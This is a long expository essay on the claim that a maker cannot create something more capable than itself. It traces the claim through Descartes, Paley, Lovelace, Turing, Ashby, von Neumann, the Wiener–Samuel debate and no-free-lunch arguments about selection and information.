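# Evolution, institutions and tools as precedents for making something more capable than its maker

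## What it means for a maker to be surpassed by what it makes

The ceiling claim is that a maker cannot produce a system more capable than itself. The maker can be a person, a group or a mindless process such as natural selection. Theologians and philosophers argued over versions of the claim long before engineers did. Since the middle of the twentieth century, the argument has mostly been about whether programmers can write programs that outdo them and, more recently, whether AI systems can design AI systems better than themselves.

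People who reject the claim that a maker cannot make something more capable than itself usually point to precedents. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human beings. Companies and scientific communities solve problems that no member could solve alone, and a cheap calculator multiplies faster than the engineers who designed it. People who find the claim plausible reply that nobody planned human beings, that no one person built a scientific community, and that a calculator does only arithmetic. Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides comparing different things.

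### Why the claim seems obvious

Ordinary experience seems to support the idea that a maker cannot make something greater than itself. A teacher cannot dictate a proof she does not know, and a photocopy of a photocopy is worse than the original. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes turned this intuition into a metaphysical principle. He argued that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself, because any surplus would have had to come from nothing. He thought it followed that the more perfect cannot arise from the less perfect. On his view, only something that already contains everything found in a stone can produce a stone, and only something of at least the same order of perfection as heat can warm a cold object. He then used the principle in a proof of God's existence, reasoning that because he was finite, his idea of an infinite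 being must have come from something infinite.

The principle gives the ceiling claim less support than it seems to. Descartes ranks things by kind, so that an infinite substance has more reality than a finite one, and a substance has more than a mere quality. A stone and a human mind are both finite substances, so the ranking does not seem to rule out a person building a machine that reasons better than people do. A defender could dispute this reading, since Descartes lists intelligence among God's perfections. He also lets a cause hold what it gives "in some higher form", which is how God can heat things without being hot. And he speaks of the *total* cause, which for any real product includes the maker's tools, teachers and materials as well as the maker.

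John Locke made the same sort of argument in 1690 about makers without minds. He argued that matter and motion could never produce thought, whatever shapes they took, just as nothingness could never produce matter. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes the passage in *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995).

In *Natural Theology*, William Paley (1802) emphasized the maker's understanding. He argued that someone who finds a watch on the ground and sees how its parts fit together will infer a maker who "comprehended its construction, and designed its use". His second chapter considers a difficult case, in which the watch contains machinery that produces another watch like itself, so the second watch's immediate maker understands nothing. Paley held that the inference still holds, since somebody must have contrived the first watch and its power to make others.

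Ada Lovelace brought the question to computing in the 1840s, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Alan Turing, 1950) quotes her as writing that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark concerns where ideas come from, so it is compatible with the engine outdoing everybody at calculation, which she expected it to do. Her notes mention some 295 published coefficients for the moon's motion, which three astronomers had worked out. Fourteen differed in sign, and only 101 of the rest agreed exactly. She thought the disagreements were usually due to errors in the working, which the engine would eliminate.

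### Surpassing a person, a community or a process

"More capable than its maker" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the maker. The easiest comparison is with one individual. A toolmaker makes a straightedge using an older straightedge, which somebody made using one older still. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (Dennett, 2009) traces this regress back to crude early examples and notes that tolerances tightened over time. In its example from the 1960s, the unevenness of the surface shows only at a magnification of a million. No toolmaker's hand or eye is that accurate, so the accuracy has to come from a test. Joseph Whitworth, a Victorian engineer, popularised a method in which the worker scrapes three rough plates until every pair fits. All three must then be flat, because a bulging plate and a hollow one can fit each other, but a third plate can't fit both.

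A harder standard is for a product to surpass the whole community that made it, not just its designer. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title, and Dennett recalls that hundreds of people, many of them women and many with degrees in mathematics, did the calculations for science and engineering. A phone now does more arithmetic in a minute than all of them did in their careers, so a product has met this standard, at least at arithmetic. But a community that has made a useful thing also owns it, and people with computers will always do at least as well as the computers alone. A fair comparison is therefore with the community as it was before the product existed. The dispute between the AI researcher François Chollet and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over self-improving machines depends partly on whether one mind or a whole civilisation counts as the maker.

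One can also compare a product with the process that made it. Natural selection produced people, and people have produced tobacco plants that glow in the dark because they carry firefly genes. Dennett puts the chance of such a plant arising without human beings and their tools at nil. People are therefore far better than natural selection at moving a chosen gene from an insect into a plant. Dennett would resist saying that people have beaten evolution, since he counts the tobacco as one more fruit of the tree of life. He sees human culture as a "crane", his term for a device, like sex or language, that evolution happened to produce and that speeds up further design. Whether people have surpassed evolution depends on whether one counts them as part of it.

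In each of these cases, the product beats its maker at only one task. A straightedge is straighter than anything its maker could draw freehand, but it does nothing else. Genetic engineers can move a firefly gene, but nobody has built a firefly from raw chemicals, which natural selection did. A telescope is enough to refute the ceiling claim if it means that no product can beat its maker at anything. People care about the version that says no product can beat its maker across most of the tasks the maker can do. That version is vague, and a single example can't settle it, because the verdict depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts.

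### Design and selection

The larva of the caddis fly makes a sieve that strains food out of water. The sieve looks much like a lobster trap, and an engineer could explain the features of both in similar terms. Dennett takes his diagram of the trap from a patent application that gives the reasons for each feature, so somebody knew them. Nobody knew the reasons for the sieve's features, which are not in the larva's brain and cannot be stored by natural selection. Dennett adds that trap-makers may have found some of the trap's features by trial and error over the centuries. So a working thing can come from design, where someone has in mind what the parts are for, or from selection, where variants arise and the better ones persist. Most human artefacts probably come from a mixture of the two.

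The psychologist Donald Campbell stated the general form of selection in a 1960 paper, *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. Selection requires a source of variations, a consistent test that picks among them, and a way of preserving and copying those that pass. Variations are blind if they are produced without advance knowledge of which will succeed, so they need not be random. One example is the search in Turing's paper for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who starts at 51 and goes up one at a time reaches the answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. The search is systematic but still blind in Campbell's sense, because nothing about 51 or 52 indicates where the answer lies.

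Campbell thought that every real gain in knowledge, including creative thought, comes from blind trials and selection. He explained foresight, an apparent counterexample, as a shortcut built by earlier blind trials. Eyesight, for instance, spares an animal from bumping into things, but the eye is itself a product of selection. On this view, selection also produced design, and a designer who tries out ideas in her head is running the same process faster and with less effort. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts that the psychologist David Rosenbaum later went further, describing the mind as a population of neural systems, none as intelligent as the person, that compete and cooperate with nobody in charge. Campbell's version is difficult to test. A chess player who sees why a plan fails does not choose the next one blindly, but a follower of Campbell can always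 attribute her insight to earlier blind trials.

Blind variation achieves very little unless the gains add up. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten digits each. A thief who learns only whether the lock opens faces ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he can set them one by one and needs at most a hundred tries. Cumulative selection works in a similar way, keeping the better variants and varying them again so that small gains accumulate. Darwin described it as "preserving and adding up all that is good". Unlike the lock, evolution has no combination set in advance, and the test is which variants leave more descendants. But both depend on partial successes and on something that registers them, which in computing is the fitness function.

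Darwin's own wording obscured how little intelligence natural selection needs. *Natural selection according to Darwin* points out that in the first edition of the *Origin* he habitually wrote as if natural selection were an intelligent agent that watches each slight alteration and picks out the improvements. Robert Mackenzie Beverley, a hostile reader, still recognized this. In *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* (1867), he complained that the whole theory came down to one proposition, that to make a perfect and beautiful machine "it is not requisite to know how to ...", and that Darwin had put Absolute Ignorance in the place of Absolute Wisdom. Beverley signed the title page only as a graduate of the University of Cambridge, and Dennett cites him as "MacKenzie" and dates the book 1868.

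Dennett accepts Beverley's description of the theory but not the complaint. He thinks Darwin discovered that a maker need not understand what it makes, and that Turing discovered the same thing about computation, since a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls the general thesis competence without comprehension. He told Big Think that people send their children to university on the theory that comprehension is the source of competence, and that they have it backwards, since comprehension is an effect of having many competences. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that some aspects of the mind are beyond any computing machine, however long its development. Dennett calls them "mind creationists", which is a taunt and doesn't answer their arguments.

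Whichever side of that dispute is right, if natural selection produced human beings, then a maker with no understanding produced things that understand, and both Locke's argument and the general principle that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect are wrong. This would not refute the narrower claim that a mind will fail if it deliberately tries to build something more capable than itself, because it can put into the product only what it already knows. Lovelace's remark is the natural one to cite for this claim. Natural selection is not a counterexample, because it never set out to do anything.

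### Turing's reply and the child machine

Turing answered Lovelace twice in his 1950 paper, and the later answer is much better. In the earlier one, he says that the evidence available to her gave no reason to think machines had originality, but didn't show that they lacked it. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any machine of its general type that was original. He then takes up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. He says machines often surprised him, mostly because he calculated in a hurry, and that the objection assumes a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Turing is right to reject that assumption, but his reply doesn't get very far, because a person can be surprised by a machine that is in no way their superior. Turing himself expected the critic to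 credit the surprise to the person who felt it.

Turing's later answer came from the practical difficulty of programming a machine to pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if none of their work was discarded. He proposed instead to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

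Turing expected the process to go faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter could do it sooner. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can also think of a change that would probably fix it, instead of waiting for a random one. The proposal thus combines design with selection, relying on selection where the designer doesn't know what to change. Turing also noted that if the teacher can only reward and punish, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a symbolic language as well.

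Turing's reply to Lovelace follows from this. He says the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, even if he can predict its behaviour to some extent. The view that a machine can do only what its makers know how to order then seems odd, because they can order it to learn without knowing what it will learn. Like Paley's watchmaker, Turing's teacher has a purpose, but he lacks the watchmaker's understanding of how the thing he made is constructed.

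Turing had little evidence in 1950, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he called his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. His scheme also has a gap, because it replaces natural selection with the experimenter's judgment. If the test of a better machine is whether its answers seem good to the experimenter, the machine can improve only as far as he can tell good answers from bad. The maker then still limits the machine, through his ability to judge rather than his ability to build. Some tests avoid this problem because the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Chess is one, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used a chess-playing machine as his example when he asked in 1952 whether a machine could outdo its designer.

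## The mid-century argument over whether a machine can exceed its designer

Ashby asked the ninth Macy conference on cybernetics, held in New York in March 1952, whether a mechanical chess-player could outplay its designer, which he distinguished from merely beating him. An article of February 1950, which Scientific American has reprinted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, had already granted that a chess computer "might well defeat the program designer". A fast machine can do that by calculating further ahead than the designer can. Ashby therefore limited the machine to the designer's own depth, such as three moves ahead, so that any superiority had to come from better judgment about which positions are worth reaching.

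Without brute calculation, the claim that a machine cannot exceed its designer looks strong. The designer has to supply the judgment as rules, and a mediocre player can write only a mediocre player's rules. Those rules exclude moves that look bad to him, including some of the best moves in chess. A rule against giving up the queen for a pawn helps in almost every game, but a machine that obeys it will miss the rare game in which that sacrifice wins. Ashby had seen this problem by 1951. ashby.info's *Chess*, an index to his research journal, lists a note from that year that "the elimination of wrong moves at chess may eliminate too much".

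Ashby therefore wanted a source of rules that did not depend on the designer's opinions, and he chose a random one. A random device produces rules whether or not they look sensible. Nearly all of them will be worse than the designer's, but a few will be better, including some the designer would have rejected. The machine plays by the rules it has drawn, keeps those it wins with, and replaces those it loses with. After enough games, it may have rules that the designer could not have written and would not have recognised as good before seeing them win.

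Ashby's proposal is blind variation with selective retention, eight years before Campbell's paper. The designer has to know what checkmate is but not how to reach it.

### Noise, search and the results of games

Julian Bigelow, the engineer who had run the construction of John von Neumann's computer at Princeton, objected that noise adds no information. He was right about noise. If two machines draw identical random rules for playing chess, but only one learns the result of each game, that machine improves while the other plays at random forever. Whatever the first machine learns about chess must have come from the results, because the noise was the same for both.

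But Ashby's conclusion needs only the weaker premise that the random source will sometimes propose a good rule. The games can then supply the information about which rule it is. In the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, the editor likewise interprets his 1952 article on the same question to mean that a machine can show more design than its designer put in, provided it can use information from its own experience. On this reading, the machine's true designer is the person together with the environment.

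Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that a systematic search would on average do as well as a random one. He may have understated the case, because a systematic search can be faster. Suppose there are *N* possible rules, only one is good, and there is no clue which. Working down a list finds it after about *N*/2 trials on average, while drawing at random without recording the failures takes about *N*. Turing had compared the two methods in 1950 and leaned towards random search where there are many good solutions, because a random searcher needs no record of what it has tried, and a systematic one may have to get through a long stretch without solutions first. These advantages are practical, and neither gives the machine any information about chess.

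Wiesner's point removes the random source from Ashby's argument, but the conclusion still holds, because the search only has to extend beyond the rules the designer approves of. A machine that tried every rule in alphabetical order and kept the winners, for example, could outplay a designer who knew none of the winning rules.

Bigelow then asked instead whether the machine could gather statistics faster than its maker. This concedes most of what Ashby wanted. If knowledge of good play comes from the record of games, the designer's skill doesn't limit the machine, and whichever of them collects and uses more games can end up knowing more. The dispute is then about rates of learning, which engineers can measure and improve, rather than whether a product can exceed its maker in principle. But the new question also weakens a distinction Ashby had made. He had ruled out machines that win by calculating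 faster, and Bigelow's machine wins by learning faster. Because speed is now a way of acquiring judgment, Ashby's line between a deeper strategy and mere power becomes harder to draw.

### Intelligence as selection

Ashby generalised the argument in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He thought society's problems had become too difficult for the people who had to solve them, and that it was useless to wait for a genius, because intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. He compared waiting for one to a Roman engineer's plan to breed stronger slaves. A modern workman controls a thousand horsepower although his muscles supply only about a tenth of one, and Ashby remarked that an intelligence-amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. His argument rests on the comparison with physical power, not on the IQ figure, which is meaningless because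 IQ ranks people against one another.

Ashby supposed that medieval engineers often said no machine worked by a man could give out more work than the man put in. A stoker who keeps a factory running with a shovel seems to refute this, but energy is conserved both when he lifts coal into the furnace and when the coal burns and drives the wheels. His small effort releases a large store of energy that he did not supply.

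For this to carry over, intelligence must also come in amounts and be releasable in stages. Ashby proposed that intelligence is selection, because solving a problem means picking an answer out of the possible ones. Producing the possible answers is easy. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has thirteen symbols, and if each could be any of fifty signs, 73 binary digits are enough to encode it. If a molecule's turns to left and right as it collides with others are read as binary digits, then by Ashby's calculation the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They produce every false equation of the same length just as readily, whereas a mathematician rejects the false ones.

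Ashby measured selection in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices needed to single something out. In his example, a man who wants a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and makes a one-bit selection by choosing Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, so his one-bit selection leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

The arithmetic is correct, but the example shows only how a small choice can draw on a large store of existing knowledge. It doesn't show how a machine could find an answer that nobody has yet written down. The secretary can find the number only because somebody compiled the directory, which plays the part of the stoker's coal. The man could narrow his choice to two names only because he had already learned of two plumbers.

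Ashby's design for that harder case couples a solving-machine to the part of the world that has the problem. The designer builds the machine to keep disturbing the world with random changes until certain conditions hold, and then to stop. Ashby's sample specification was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The machine selects an organisation of society that meets the conditions the designer chose.

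Ashby had built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat, whose four interconnected boxes each control a needle. If a bystander sets the connections so that the needles won't stay in the middle, the machine tries settings from a table of random numbers until they do. Ashby had provided about 300,000 combinations without foreseeing which would restore stability. The homeostat shows that a designer can leave the choice of settings to the machine, but Ashby could have centred four needles himself, so it doesn't show a machine doing something its designer couldn't.

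Ashby also proved that if such a system settles down, it settles on a state that satisfies the designer's conditions. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will settle. Cosma Shalizi points out in his notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that some chaotic systems wander indefinitely, contrary to Ashby's claim in *Design for a Brain* that every isolated system of the kind he studied moves towards equilibrium. Even a search that is certain to end may take too long to be useful.

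Ashby devoted the second half of the paper to this problem of time. If an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. A machine that can test only complete answers, at one a second, needs about 10¹⁹⁹³ years to try them all. At a million every microsecond, it still needs about 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. But if it can test each component separately, like a thief whose lock clicks at every correct dial, it needs at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one a second. A test that always halves the remaining possibilities would be faster still, because log₂ 100¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 6,644, so about that many yes-or-no tests would be enough. The three methods search the same number of possible answers but differ in how much the machine learns from each failure.

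Ashby thought that social and economic systems can often be partly divided in this way, because many of their variables stay constant for long periods, but he admitted that nobody had adequately explored how many real problems can be. He also listed other ways to shorten a search. One is to search in a model instead of in the world, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. Another is to use what is already known about where solutions lie. In a small example with black and white squares, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials to hit a black square if they are scattered at random, and no more than about 2.4 if he knows how they cluster.

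Ashby now decided that chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving a rook by one square can change the value of a position abruptly, whereas most quantities in nature vary smoothly. His own chess calculation is also misleading, because it counts possibilities as if each side moved all its men at once. He gave each side ten men with six moves apiece, counted 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step and 6⁴⁰ over two moves by each side, and concluded that a machine checking a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. Since a player moves only one man at a time, there are about 60 options at each step and 60⁴, or roughly 13 million, over the four moves, which the same machine could check in 13 seconds. The number of possibilities still grows exponentially as one looks further ahead, so his general point holds.

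### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Ashby's machine gets better at a task, but it doesn't build another machine. Von Neumann had considered machines that do in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which he offered only as a general outline. He returned to the subject the following year in lectures at the University of Illinois, which his colleague Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He began with two observations that each seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated ones. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, apparently because an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it, as well as the equipment for reading the description and carrying it out. In a passage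 reproduced in Quotewise's *John von Neumann*, he says this gives a very strong impression that complication is "degenerative", falling at each step from maker to product. This is a better argument for the ceiling claim than Descartes or Lovelace gave.

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things", and he admitted that the concept was vague and unscientific. To make the question tractable, he imagined a container with an unlimited supply of elementary parts of perhaps a dozen kinds, including idealised neurons, muscles, energy sources, and devices that join and cut. An automaton floats among the parts, picking them up and putting them together. The construction needs three machines. The first, a general constructor, reads a tape and builds whatever it describes. The second copies tapes. The third, a controller, has the copier duplicate the tape, has the constructor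 build the thing described, and puts the duplicate inside it.

The three together form a machine, D. If D receives a tape describing D, it builds another D and gives it a copy of the tape, so it reproduces itself. A description that had to include a description of itself would never end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the tape both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy without interpreting. If the tape describes D and another device, F, then D builds a machine that has everything D has plus F. That machine also receives a copy of the tape, so its offspring have F too. A random change to the description of F produces a different device, and the descendants inherit the change. A product therefore need not be less complicated than its maker. Complication falls from maker to product below some threshold, where a machine is too simple to contain a constructor and a copier, but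 above that threshold it can increase without any fixed limit.

The construction is a consistent example of a machine that can give rise to more complex machines, so it removes a supposed logical barrier, as WordDisk's *Von Neumann universal constructor* points out. Before it, one might have thought that no machine could do this, and therefore that organisms, which do, could not be machines.

The example leaves open where the description of F comes from. D contributes nothing to it and would build a useless F as readily as a useful one. If an engineer writes the tape, the engineer has designed F, and D is like a printing press that prints a book its builder could not have written. If the description changes at random, something has to sort the few improvements from the many failures, and the construction includes no such test. A longer parts list also doesn't necessarily mean a greater potentiality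 to do things. A machine that worked out a better F for itself would be closer to the "ultraintelligent machine" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, but von Neumann's constructor only carries out the instructions it is given.

Von Neumann also acknowledged that taking the parts for granted left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half, because it didn't explain how real molecules could do what the parts do. He later worked out a version in which the parts are cells on a grid, each changing state according to its neighbours. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that the grid is highly susceptible to signal errors. This is a weakness because the machines are meant to become more complex through random changes that leave them working. Von Neumann was after this growth in complexity as well as copying, and Barry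 McMullin's slides, *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, label machine self-reproduction "Burks' Problem", after von Neumann's editor. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, credits von Neumann with the idea of a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose factory.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers well enough to beat him. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, made it his main example in a lecture in December 1959. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he entirely rejected the popular view that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers",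 and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

Wiener's case depends on how the program learns. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, with a fixed weight for each. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would best have separated the wins from the losses, and uses those in later play. The programmer chooses the factors but not the weights. Wiener conceded that the list of factors could be rigid and that the checkers machines were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy at every stage. He still thought the machines showed originality, both in tactics nobody had foreseen and in the weighting itself.

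Samuel answered in *Science* that September. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a line of the reply in which he names Wiener and insists that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he allowed an exception for the occasional malfunction. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

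Samuel and Wiener largely agreed about what the checkers program did. Samuel knew that it could beat him, and Wiener knew that it adjusted its weights by a procedure Samuel had written. They disagreed about what it means for a machine to originate a strategy, which these facts do not settle. Wiener thought a machine did so if its maker neither chose nor foresaw the strategy, and the program met that standard. Samuel's definition required the machine to produce something that does not follow from its instructions, which no working program could ever do.

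Samuel's slogan is false on one natural reading. If "put in" means put in by the programmer, then the records of games against other opponents are a counterexample, since the program learns things about checkers from them that Samuel did not know. If it means put in from any source, the slogan is true, but it no longer limits the machine to the designer's ability. Bigelow's point about noise and the editor's remark about the environment as co-designer apply here too.

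Samuel saw that the slogan might also apply to people. To disagree with him, he wrote, one must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines do. He meant both options to be unattractive, but many philosophers accept something close to the second. They would say that a chess master's ideas also derive, by rules she did not choose, from her genes, her teachers and the games she has played, so by Samuel's standard she originates nothing either. This disagreement is about free will, and results in checkers cannot settle it.

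They also disagreed about danger, a question that depends more on the facts than on originality. Wiener worried mainly about speed. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after the machine has finished. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. The factory has no will and does exactly what its programmers specified, so Samuel's denial that machines have intentions of their own doesn't answer the example. Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) repeats the reassurance, calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and urging that machines take over problems that seem to require intelligence.

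Samuel had not changed his mind about the danger by 1981, when he drafted comments on Wiener's work in a letter to the mathematician P. R. Masani. He called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession". But he also criticised Wiener for having expected too little of computers in the early 1950s, and predicted that they would enter many of the domains Wiener had thought closed to them.

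## Where selection gets its information, and how fast

Suppose someone has to guess a string of 20 binary digits and learns after each guess only whether the whole string is right. There are 2²⁰ possible strings, so random guessing takes about a million tries on average. If she can instead test each digit separately, keeping it if it is right and drawing again if it is wrong, each digit takes two draws on average, and the whole string takes about 40 draws.

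As in Ashby's searches, the two methods differ in how much she learns from a failure. A failed digit gives her a full bit of information, because she could work out the right one, but a failed string gives her only about 0.0000014 bits, because it rules out one possibility in a million. Either way, all 20 bits come from the test, as Bigelow's objection about noise implies.

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so it can't test genes one at a time. But a total score is nearly as good. Suppose the guesser learns only how many of the 20 digits are right. She changes one digit at random and undoes the change if the total falls. If she starts with ten digits wrong, the first improvement takes 20/10 = 2 tries on average, the next takes 20/9, and so on up to 20 for the last, which adds up to about 59 tries.

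These shortcuts assume, without any guarantee, that a partly right string scores better than a wrong one and that the right value for one digit doesn't depend on the others. If only the complete string scores, selection can't favor any string until one is completely right by chance. That is why experimenters working with Avida's evolving computer programs tried removing the rewards for simpler steps.

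Epistasis means that the effect of one part of the genome depends on another part. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, use a standard model to show how much it can limit selection. A population starts with a random genome, and helpful mutations spread until no single change would help. Without epistasis, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three quarters of the sites. With maximal epistasis, where a change at any site alters the effects of changes at all the others, it stops after about ln(3*L* − 1) mutations, where *L* is the number of sites. For a bacterium with five million sites, that is about 17 mutations, which leaves almost all of the genome as random as at the start.

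### The no-free-lunch theorem

Selection therefore depends on the kind of problem it faces. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a general result about this dependence. Take a finite set of points to search and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, *f*, assigns a score to every point. An algorithm, *a*, chooses the next point to try on the basis of the points and scores it has seen so far. Let *d* be the sequence of scores from its first *m* trials, not counting repeat visits to the same point. Then for any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

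Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, every algorithm therefore has the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest. Even a method that always moves downhill does as well, on average, at finding the highest point as one that always moves uphill.

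When all assignments of scores are equally likely, the scores of the points already tried give no information about the others. With 20-digit binary strings and scores from 0 to 20, there are 21 to the power of 1,048,576 possible problems. In nearly all of them, a string's score is unrelated to the scores of strings that differ from it by one digit, so "count the correct digits" is a very unusual problem.

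The theorem would count against selection if the world's problems were drawn evenly from this collection. They aren't, and Wolpert and Macready say that the problems practitioners face are certainly not distributed that way. But they add that regularity alone is not enough, because the algorithm has to match the particular regularity. Hill climbing is useless if the regularities have nothing to do with which points are neighbours. Selection acting on small mutations suits a world in which similar genomes usually have similar fitness. An engineer would need to know this to justify choosing the method in advance, but the method works whether or not anyone knows it.

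*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) uses Laplace's rule of succession to illustrate how much an algorithm has to assume. Chollet had cited the theorem against general intelligence. The rule predicts the next toss of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after four heads and no tails, the chance of tails is 1/6. The rule assumes that the coin has some fixed bias, but not which side it favours or by how much.

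The rule does better on some sequences only by doing worse on others. Over ten tosses, it gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/11, whereas somebody who thinks all sequences equally likely gives it 1/1,024. But it gives any particular sequence of five heads and five tails a probability of 1/2,772, less than half of 1/1,024. If all sequences were equally likely, the rule would do worse on average. But a person who believed that would still expect tails half the time after a thousand heads. In a world with biased coins, the rule's predictions approach the bias, whatever it is, and they lose little accuracy if the coin is fair. MIRI concludes that a learner can be very general without being good at every conceivable problem, because most conceivable problems never come up.

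### The conservation-of-information argument

One can still ask why the method and the world fit each other. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who defends intelligent design, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University, take up this question in *The Search for a Search*. They argue that when a search beats blind guessing, it owes its success to information that was already there.

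They compare the chance *p* that a blind search finds the target with the chance *q* that the actual search does, and call log₂(*q*/*p*) the "active information". With 100 tries at the 20-digit binary string, blind guessing has a chance of about one in 10,500, while the digit-by-digit method almost always succeeds, so its active information is about 13.4 bits.

Then they treat choosing a search as itself a search. Suppose that all possible searches do no better on average than blind guessing. Their mean chance of success is then *p*, so at most a fraction *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or more, since otherwise the mean would be higher. A search picked blindly would have at most about one chance in 10,500 of being as good as the digit-by-digit method. Finding a good search therefore takes at least as many bits as the search saves, and the same problem arises in searching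 for a way to choose searches.

The arithmetic is correct. This form of the argument is also compatible with selection working. Its only conclusion is that selection can't be the ultimate source of the information. ID The Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Dembski, describes the information in a search as "redistributed from pre-existing sources".

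Most biologists could accept that wording, because the environment is a pre-existing source. In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and Tom English reply to a later version of the argument. They object to averaging over all possible searches, because many of those ignore fitness or even prefer the less fit. Once organisms differ in fitness and the fitter ones leave more offspring, the remaining searches do much better than blind guessing. Physics narrows the possibilities further. Things that are far apart usually interact weakly, so most genes don't interact strongly with most others, and small genetic changes tend to have small effects. The 20-digit string is easy to find for roughly the same reason. Wolpert criticized Dembski's earlier use of the no-free-lunch theorem more harshly, calling it "written in jello", according to Wikipedia's *No-free-lunch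 theorem*.

Dembski can still reasonably ask why physics has these regularities, but that question is about the origin of physical law, and a biologist can explain how selection made the eye without answering it. The argument also gives little support to the ceiling claim because, like Samuel's slogan, it allows the information to come from a source other than the maker. And the theorem applies to minds too. An engineer needs information to pick a good search method, so if the argument put a ceiling on natural selection, it would also put one on her.

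The mathematician John Baez, in *information geometry 8*, describes evolution as a process that transfers information from the world to the species, much as experiments transfer it to a scientist. The parallel is exact in a simple model. If a type makes up a fraction *p* of the population and its fitness is *w* times the average, its share in the next generation is *pw*. Bayes's rule updates the probability of a hypothesis in the same way, where *w* is the probability the hypothesis gave to the evidence, divided by the average across hypotheses. If two types are equally common and one leaves three times as many offspring, their shares become 75% and 25%. If two hypotheses are equally likely and the evidence is three times as probable under one of them, their probabilities also become 75% and 25%.

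### How many bits a generation

The environment may contain far more information than a population has time to absorb. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) traces the study of this limit to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who showed that spreading a gene variant through a whole population takes the same number of selective deaths whether selection is strong or weak. Motoo Kimura later equated that number of deaths with the information gained.

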